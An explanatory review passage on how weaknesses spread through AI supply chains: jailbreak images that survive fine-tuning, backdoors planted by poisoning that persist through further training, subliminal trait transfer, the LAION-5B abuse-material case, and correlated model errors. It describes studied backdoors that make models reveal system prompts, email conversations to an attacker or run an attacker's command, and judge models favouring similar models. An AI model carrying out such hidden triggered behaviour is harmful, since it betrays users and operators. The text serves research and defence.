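Fine-tuning can appear to remove a weakness that is still there. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, a model that reads images and text. They created images that jailbroke the base models, then tried the same images on models they had fine-tuned from them on a dataset designed to teach safer responses.

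Ordinary jailbreak images worked on the base models 80% to 99% of the time. They still worked on the fine-tuned models 24% to 71% of the time when fine-tuning left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, but never when it changed that part.

Wang and colleagues also designed images to keep working when a model's weights change, and combined them with text instructions. This attack worked on 96.4% of harmful requests to the smaller fully fine-tuned model and 86.5% of those to the larger one. The text instructions alone worked less than 6% of the time. A developer who tested a fully fine-tuned model with only the earlier images might therefore have wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

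The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave a set phrase of agreement and used no words of refusal, so a success does not prove that the rest of the answer was harmful. A second test, which gives better evidence of harm, used the images without the extra instructions and asked the larger model to continue pieces of text. One scoring tool rated 58% of the continuations toxic, compared with 15% without an attack.

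The images transferred poorly to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. Switching to a new base can therefore remove an inherited weakness that remains after fine-tuning the old one, although the new base may have weaknesses of its own. The approach was also less effective on text, working 13% to 40% of the time when Tan and colleagues adapted it to language models.

Fine-tuning can also introduce new weaknesses. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger model on a general dataset, changing only the part that handles language. With no attack, the model failed to refuse 0.4% of harmful requests before this training and 45% afterwards. Someone investigating an unsafe derivative would therefore need to test the base model too before blaming its developer.

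Attackers can exploit inherited jailbreaks without tampering with the base model, because anyone can download an open base model and search for its weaknesses. Publishing a model's lineage helps users check whether a newly discovered flaw might affect them, but it also lets attackers identify which base model to practise on.

### Defences against inherited jailbreaks

Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their purpose-built attack on models fine-tuned from four bases. A filter that looks for unnatural text had no effect. The other defences included reminders to behave safely, examples of refusals in the fine-tuning data, and a method that disrupts unsafe patterns inside the model. With the most effective defence for each base, the attack still succeeded 47% to 67% of the time.

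The researchers' own defence reduced this to between 18% and 31%. Before fine-tuning, the developer secretly rearranges and rescales the base model's weights without changing its outputs. The fine-tuned models did about as well on ordinary tasks as before.

The reason this works is unclear. The rearranged model gives the same outputs as the original, so any jailbreak for one also works on the other until fine-tuning begins. The protection must therefore come from the fine-tuning itself, perhaps because rescaled weights change by different amounts during training. If so, the protection could depend on how a developer fine-tunes, and very light training might provide little of it.

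### Backdoors after further training

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A model learns to name capital cities and to correct users who suggest the wrong one. In some training examples, an attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger" and changes the answer to agree with the user. The model then answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor, but when the phrase is present it agrees with nearly every mistake the user makes.

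In the example, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. If clean accuracy stays the same, normal testing will not reveal the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) drew attention to backdoors that survive safety training. Researchers have since studied whether backdoors also survive ordinary fine-tuning by users unaware of them.

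Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, planted backdoors in three small language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger made the models refuse to answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, as a cautious user might. The table shows the attack success rate before and after this fine-tuning.

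| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Trigger chosen for its immediate effect | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct editing of the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Trigger chosen to survive fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The researchers then trained the models on mathematics and programming. The purpose-built backdoor in the last row still worked 99% to 100% of the time. The backdoor in the second row worked 15% to 29% of the time; its success rate fell sharply in two of the models but rose from 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Directly edited backdoors also lasted well, but they had worked only about half to two-thirds of the time before this training.

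To make a backdoor last, Cui and colleagues chose a trigger for which the attacker's training and the user's clean training would change the model in similar ways. They measured the similarity between the gradients from the two kinds of training on a scale from −1 to 1, using the model's internal representations instead of all its weights. The similarity was 0.60 for this trigger and 0.20 for a fixed trigger of rare words. This fits the idea that clean training can strengthen a backdoor, but it does not fully explain the results. To a first approximation, clean training should strengthen a backdoor whenever the similarity is positive, yet it weakened the backdoor with the rare-word trigger.

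The purpose-built backdoor survived the mathematics and programming stage almost perfectly partly because Cui and colleagues had mixed clean film reviews into the training data. Developers often include some data from an earlier task so that the model does not forget it, but this can also preserve a backdoor attached to that task. When the researchers left the reviews out, the backdoor's success rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy at judging reviews was 81% instead of 88%.

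A careful user might have noticed something wrong with this model, because after both stages of training it solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model without a backdoor. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers reversed the order of the two stages, and the smallest model showed no such loss.

Cui and colleagues tested a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model. It caught 99% of inputs that contained the trigger but flagged 10% of normal inputs. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, an operator would get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

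A backdoor can also survive the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted during pretraining with altered text that made up 0.1% of the data. One of the two designs survived several stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other was much weaker. After pretraining, the larger model averaged 58.5% on standard tests with a backdoor and 58.3% without one.

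### A trigger that users set off themselves

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that activate when an input reaches a certain length, rather than when it contains a particular phrase. One made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's operator gives it.

The researchers planted this backdoor using a programming dataset and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by subject. Fine-tuning removed more than half of the backdoor's effect, reducing the attack success rate to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a user who checked only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

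In a separate experiment, the backdoor was triggered by the length of a conversation and made the model try to email the conversation to an attacker. The model did so in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and in 75% of those with at least 700. The researchers did not fine-tune the model again before this test. If such a backdoor did survive fine-tuning, it could be more dangerous in a shared base than one triggered by a secret phrase, because ordinary users could trigger it just by continuing to talk, without an attacker having to get the phrase into each downstream system.

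Wen and colleagues tried three existing defences. The first deletes unusual words, but the attack still worked at least 90% of the time because there was no trigger word to delete. The second looks for suspicious outputs, but it did not detect the backdoor. The third mixes an input with other text and checks how much the answer changes. It could expose the backdoor only when the added text happened to push the input past the length that triggers it. Developers who know about this kind of trigger could test for it by comparing the model's answers to similar inputs of different lengths.

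### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

Some backdoors do nothing until a user fine-tunes the model. Jin and colleagues designed one for image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers that other software can use. An attacker trains an encoder on both a normal task and a backdoor, then trains it to suppress the backdoor before releasing it. When a user fine-tunes the encoder for a similar task, the backdoor becomes active again.

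In one test, the trigger made a model label satellite pictures as parking lots. The attack succeeded 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards, so testing the encoder for this backdoor before fine-tuning would not have revealed it.

Another test used tissue images from several hospitals. After fine-tuning, the trigger changed the model's answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" in 72% of the tumour images from a hospital whose data the user had not trained on.

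The attacker has to guess roughly what users will do with the encoder. When a user fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, the trigger for a backdoor designed around photographs of house numbers changed only 0.04% of answers. One compromised encoder might therefore expose many hospitals that examine similar tissue without affecting users with unrelated tasks.

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences. Two that try to reconstruct the trigger produced only one correct alarm, and it identified the wrong type of image. Another appeared to filter out the attack, but it also rejected 79% to 89% of normal images.

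Three attempted repairs did not last. In one, the researchers removed parts of the fine-tuned model that were inactive on normal images. This reduced the attack success rate to 20% but also cut the model's accuracy from 93% to 62%. When they retrained the model to recover its accuracy, the attack success rate rose to 48%. A developer who repairs a model this way would need to test it again after any further training.

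The seventh defence, CLIP-Inspector, was much better, but it works only on CLIP, a widely used family of models that connect images and text, and not on the other types of encoder in the study. It detected the backdoor in all five CLIP models tested and reduced the attack success rate to about 2%, while the models kept 95% accuracy on normal images.

### Inheritance without copied weights

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The student may have a different structure and does not start from the teacher's weights. If the training inputs do not contain a backdoor's trigger, the student is not trained on the teacher's response to it.

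Ordinary backdoors therefore tend to disappear. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in image classifiers. The backdoors worked at least 96% of the time in the teacher models and less than 1% of the time in the student models.

The researchers then built backdoors around visual patterns that already occur in normal photographs. These patterns came up often during distillation, along with the teacher's wrong answers, so the student models learned to make the same mistakes. The attack worked 95% to 99% of the time in students with a structure similar to the teacher's, and 85% to 96% of the time in two students with different structures.

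Whether the backdoors survived distillation depended on the photographs used. When Lee and colleagues removed every picture of the type of object the attacker wanted the model to report, the attack success rate fell to 0%. The backdoors also lowered the larger teacher's accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, which a user with a clean model for comparison might notice.

One existing defence removed the backdoor based on small image patches from both teachers but hardly affected the one based on broader patterns. Another, fine-tuning on a small amount of clean data, reduced the broader backdoor to 3% in the smaller teacher but left it at almost 100% in the larger one. These experiments covered only image models, so they do not show how often language models pass on backdoors in this way. A language model can also pass on other traits when it writes training data for another model.

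### Evidence from real models

None of these studies reports finding an inherited backdoor in a widely used base model. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, mostly in models much smaller than today's best ones. Cui and colleagues used language models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Jin and colleagues used image encoders.

The laboratory attackers also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could design a backdoor around a task that they expected users to train on, and they did not have to persuade anyone to adopt the altered model. Persuading people may be easier than it seems, since the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face attracted many downloads. But most developers who build on a popular base download it from the account of the company that trained it, so to reach them an attacker would usually need to compromise that company, its account or its training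 data.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none, because several experimental backdoors barely affected accuracy on clean inputs and many of the detectors missed them. But researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work than ones that fail, and a real attacker's first attempt might resemble the ordinary backdoors that fine-tuning often removed.

The evidence for inherited jailbreaks is stronger because it does not depend on a hypothetical attacker tampering with the base model. Tan et al. and Wang et al. found the weaknesses in models that Meta, Google, Alibaba and others had released for anyone to use.

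## How does a bad dataset reach many models?

Two models that share no weights can still have the same flaw if their developers trained them on the same data. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public collection of image links and captions. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in it.

### From web links to image generators

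LAION, a German non-profit, released the LAION-5B dataset in 2022 so that academic researchers could train image models on as much data as large companies use. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the dataset from Common Crawl, the free web archive. Web pages often attach a short description to an image for people who use screen readers. The team collected the addresses of images with such descriptions, downloaded the images, and used OpenAI's CLIP model to score how well each description matched its image. They kept 5.85 billion of the original 50 billion pairs.

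Each entry in the published dataset gives an image's web address, description and size, along with automatic scores such as the estimated chance that the image is sexual, but not the image itself. Anyone training a model on the dataset must download the images from the websites that host them. LAION therefore had no control over what was at each address when someone downloaded it. Schuhmann and colleagues advised against using the dataset for anything except academic research.

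According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, Stable Diffusion's developers began training version 1.1 of the image generator on the 2.32 billion English entries. They then trained version 1.2 from version 1.1, and version 1.5 from version 1.2, using smaller selections of better-looking images. Someone who checked only the last stage of training would not learn that version 1.5 was built on earlier training with the full set of English entries.

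### What LAION withdrew and reissued

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared the dataset with fingerprints of known abuse images, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find other possible instances for outside organisations to verify. The 1,008 instances were 0.000017% of the dataset, and LAION's filters had missed them.

LAION (2023) took its datasets offline and asked users to delete their copies or remove the suspected links. It later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only one day before Stanford published them.

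The corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, came out in August 2024 with about 5.5 billion entries. LAION (2024) had checked the old dataset against 16.2 million fingerprints, mostly from child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. Many of the others probably no longer worked. The figure of 2,236 is an upper limit for material those organisations already knew about, but the check could not find abuse images that nobody had recorded.

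LAION also removed millions of other entries that its filters flagged as risky. People with an old copy can compare it with the new one and delete every entry missing from the new one. Because most of the removed entries are harmless, the comparison does not reveal which links led to illegal images.

### Why nobody could list every affected model

Users of LAION-5B did not have to register or report what they trained, and few models on Hugging Face name their training data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* notes that nobody could list the image generators derived from LAION-5B.

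Even a complete list of users would not have shown which illegal images a model had trained on. The model card for Stable Diffusion gives 237,000 training steps for the first stage, with 2,048 images per step. That is about 485 million images, or roughly a fifth of the English entries if none came up twice, so the model may never have trained on a particular image in the dataset. Some links would also have stopped working before the developers downloaded the images. Investigators would need a record of every download and training step to identify the illegal images used.

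Existing public records of which models used a dataset can be misleading. A Hugging Face page lists several models as trained on part of Re-LAION-5B, although their developers last updated them in October 2023, ten months before that dataset's release. The models were presumably trained on the withdrawn original, LAION-5B, but someone searching for models that used it could miss them.

Copies of the models add to the difficulty. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024. Thiel had called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, though Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. Another Hugging Face account still offers an identical copy, and the site does not count the copy's downloads.

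It is also unclear how much the illegal images changed any model. Fewer than half of the matches from Thiel's fingerprints were in the English entries that Stable Diffusion used. LAION-5B also contained much legal adult material, which may have contributed to the model's ability to produce abusive images.

### Honest mistakes in shared data

A dataset can also pass on unintended errors. According to Stable Diffusion's model card, training mainly on English descriptions made white and Western cultures the default in the model's pictures. Other models trained on the same data could have the same bias, even if their developers never used Stable Diffusion. CLIP's mistakes could spread too, because LAION used CLIP to choose which image-text pairs to keep.

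Wrong labels are another example. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. The figure was about 6% for the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that identifies every photograph correctly scores 94%. One that has learned to repeat some of the errors can score higher, so developers who rely on the test may all choose the worse model.

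The pattern of errors matters as much as their number. If annotators occasionally mislabel photographs at random, the correct labels usually outweigh the mistakes during training, but if they consistently label one kind of mushroom as another, every model trained on the photographs is likely to make the same mistake. Medical datasets carry a similar risk because many developers may copy wrong answers from the same public question sets.

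### Altering data on the web

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could deliberately alter public training data at low cost. The owner of a web address can replace the image there after a dataset has listed it, and some listed addresses were for sale. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports their estimate that about $60 would buy control of 40,000 images, or 0.01%, of LAION-400M, an earlier dataset of 400 million image-text pairs.

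LAION responded by computing a fingerprint of every image in LAION-5B. Users can reject any image that no longer matches its fingerprint, and LAION later used the same fingerprints to find links to abuse material. But users can't tell from a fingerprint alone whether an image was already harmful when LAION recorded it. The fingerprint also changes if a website recompresses the image, so users who reject every mismatch lose some good data.

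Datasets that store text instead of links avoid later changes, but an attacker may be able to alter the text before anyone collects it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on web pages, without posting any on real websites. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 72% of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that dataset builders use. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 altered documents into a dataset.

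### Why 250 documents can be enough

Poisoning means adding harmful examples to training data. Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the data the attacker controlled, which suggested that larger datasets would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

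Researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data of models of different sizes to make them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful backdoors caused increases of more than 200.

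The table shows how small a share of the training text the 250 poisoned documents were in the main experiments. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had required 0.1% of the training text, the share in an earlier study. Both columns use the researchers' average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

| Parameters | Training text | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
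|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Poisoning a larger dataset is easier when attackers need a fixed number of poisoned examples rather than a fixed percentage, because a larger dataset draws on more sources that they could alter. As in fine-tuning, clean text that lacks the trigger probably does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned ones.

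The percentage still matters if an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed:

Δ ≈ Cε^a

C and a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. By this rule, a few hundred documents among billions would hardly affect the model's general quality, even if they created a working backdoor.

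### How far the result extends

Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Producing gibberish is easier to learn than carrying out a task. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether these backdoors survived the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Further training on clean data gradually weakened another backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

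The researchers did find the same pattern for a more harmful behaviour when they poisoned fine-tuning data. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, tested a more complex backdoor, which made a model with 4 billion parameters run an attacker's command on a user's computer, even after normal later training. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, it did so on only 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, but together they suggest that more complex behaviours need more poisoned documents.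 They do not show whether the number needed would stay fixed as the dataset grew, because every model trained on the same amount of text.

The evidence on model size is mixed. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, the command backdoor worked better in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for poison that made models favour one company over a competitor. After instruction tuning on clean data, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept less than 15%. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, so neither establishes how vulnerable the best models are.

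### Data that other models write

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on preferences as well as wrong answers. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described how this can happen even when the text has nothing to do with the preference, and called it subliminal learning. A teacher model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student model fine-tuned on those lists acquired the preference.

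Cloud and colleagues found that this required the teacher and student to start from the same weights. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from weights w, and the trait changes the teacher's weights to w + d. To a first approximation, this changes the teacher's output on a prompt by Jd, where J records how strongly the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights change by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and d is:

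d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the prompt is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the result no longer holds.

This explanation is incomplete. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports no transfer with a plain method of this kind in a similar experiment. Transfer did occur with AdamW, a common method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

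Clarke and colleagues also summarise later research in which models passed on skills, backdoors and a tendency to cheat. Removing suspicious text does not reliably prevent this, because the data may contain none. In one study, the transfer almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from a teacher model without the trait.

Subliminal learning increases the shared risk from a popular base model, because one derivative may write training data for another. As with inherited jailbreaks, a shared family name is not enough for the effect to occur. EPFL's medical dataset is probably less exposed, because the model that wrote its answers came from a different family than the models trained on them.

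### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned other names. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

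The clean lists seem to help the student connect German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both a number task and "Michael", so training can attribute the German to either, and in practice it favours the task. Clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues give a formula for L, the fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows when it sees the name:

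L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, from 0 to 1, measures how similar their tasks are. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to about 76%. Adding unrelated clean data, with q = 0, does not change L.

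This also helps explain why clean data weakened the transfer in the earlier study but strengthened it here. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Clean data strengthened the transfer only if the poisoned examples had a feature that the clean ones lacked.

The effect can occur without subliminal learning. Training on outdated bird names can make a model answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give outdated bird names to a user called Michael. Adding examples that gave modern bird names to other users raised the share of 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. In another experiment, they trained the model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to care only about passing the grading test. Adding honest examples with an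 ordinary instruction raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the test-passing instruction, but hardly changed it under the ordinary one.

Clarke and colleagues used small models and mostly trained adapters, so the effect may differ in pretraining or in larger models. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer in German when trained on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones.

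If the effect occurs in practice, a publisher could test a dataset alone, find nothing wrong, and release it to people who create a backdoor by mixing it with similar clean data. Those people would need to test the model trained on the mixture, including on inputs that resemble each source. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before combining datasets, but they have not tested this defence.

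## Do systems built from the same parts fail together?

Two systems can share a part and still fail at different times, because each also has its own data, settings and safeguards. The most direct evidence comes from tests in which many AI models answer the same questions. The models often make the same mistakes, but shared parts explain only some of the overlap.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Researchers therefore often measure agreement only on the questions that both models get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. A higher rate means something leads both models to the same wrong answer.

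Another measure compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree in this way on 91%, k is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

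### Early experiments

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if failures were independent. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three would fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three instead failed the same 0.5%, the ratio would be 5.

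One experiment used US census records to train models that predicted people's employment, income and health insurance. In some sets, every model learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from a separate sample. Both kinds of set had almost the same error rates, but models trained on the same records usually made more of their errors on the same people.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how often systems failed together. Models trained from scratch to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities had more overlap in their failures than models built on CLIP. The researchers suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept models built on it from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. With a language model, one method of fine-tuning left 99.92% of the weights unchanged and another changed all of them, yet failures overlapped about as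 much with both. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor guide to how often models fail together.

### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied many more models, using answers from two public leaderboards. The last three rows of the table come from a regression that estimates how much each factor adds to agreement when the others stay the same.

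| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both models were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by having the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

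On the Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs of models with average accuracy and different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions that both got wrong. Sharing both a developer and an architecture raised that figure by about 14 percentage points. On HELM, agreement depended much more on the models' accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Architecture is only a rough measure of shared parts, because two models can have the same design without sharing any weights.

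Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers.

Shared mistakes matter when one model checks another's work. Goel and colleagues asked a large Qwen model to mark answers from a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model. It accepted 71% of the small Qwen model's answers and 67% of the Llama model's, although the Llama model had answered more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly (51% against 41%). All nine models they tested as judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

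### Does mixing model families help?

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much model families matter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that process both images and text. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Copies of a single model add even less. N voters whose errors have correlation r are worth about N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent voters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running the same model, so ten of them are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation was below 1 partly because a language model can give different answers on different runs.

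*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used models' internal activity to judge whether claims were true, and found almost no benefit from mixing model families. Pairs of models from the same family made the same wrong judgement on 8.4% of claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. The 8.9% figure is probably too high, because some weaker models appeared only in mixed pairs. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar mistakes than two Qwen models of different sizes.

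A majority vote among models can therefore be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

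It may be better to choose models by how they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models from 20 providers the same open-ended prompts, then measured how well each pair's answers compressed together. Text compresses better when it repeats patterns, so poor compression suggests that two models write differently. Such pairs chose the same wrong answer somewhat less often on ten unrelated tests. Groups of five models selected for these differences gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups whose individual models were just as accurate. Tieman and Markou think the gain is modest partly because today's models differ so little.

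### Why unrelated models make the same mistakes

Systems can fail together without sharing any parts. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers with similar training tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents also found many shared failures.

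Most language models also learn from large amounts of the same public web text. Replacing one company's model with another's does not remove this overlap.

Some of the apparent overlap comes from wrong answer keys, which make all the models that answer correctly seem to share a mistake. Better models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong keys could account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of the link between accuracy and overlap, but a wrong key can make an easy question look difficult.

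Chance also makes forecasting errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. But if two good forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, both are wrong by 90 percentage points in the same direction. Even forecasters who always gave the correct probability would have correlated errors on this measure.

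Experiments that change only the shared part give better evidence of its effect. The census experiment did this with training data. Jailbreaks made on one base model worked better on models derived from it than on most other models. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that groups of models had more concentrated weaknesses after being trained on one teacher's outputs. Shared parts cause some systems to fail together, but they cannot explain all the agreement on the leaderboards.

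### How a better algorithm can leave everyone worse off

A shared algorithm can do harm even if nobody attacks it and it never breaks down. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or with an algorithm that is more accurate than the reviewers but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list.

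Suppose there are three candidates and only one would be any good. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely. If each wrong pair makes a ranking less likely by a factor of 2 for the reviewers and 2.2 for the algorithm, the reviewers put the good candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

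| The firm uses | Rival uses its own reviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| The algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm is more likely to hire the good candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 43.8% chance of hiring that candidate, compared with 44.2% when both keep their reviewers. The algorithm gives both firms the same ranked list, so they both miss the good candidate whenever that person is last on it, which happens 12.4% of the time. With separate reviewers, the second firm may notice the good candidate when the first doesn't, and both miss that person only 11.6% of the time.

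The general proof needs two conditions. The firm that chooses second must do better with an independent ranking than with an equally accurate copy of its rival's ranking. It must also do better when its rival has chosen less accurately, because a good candidate is then more likely to remain.

As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own reviewers. At that point, both firms would do better if both used reviewers, because each would face a less accurate rival. A slightly better algorithm makes adoption the best choice for each firm, but both would still do better if both used reviewers.

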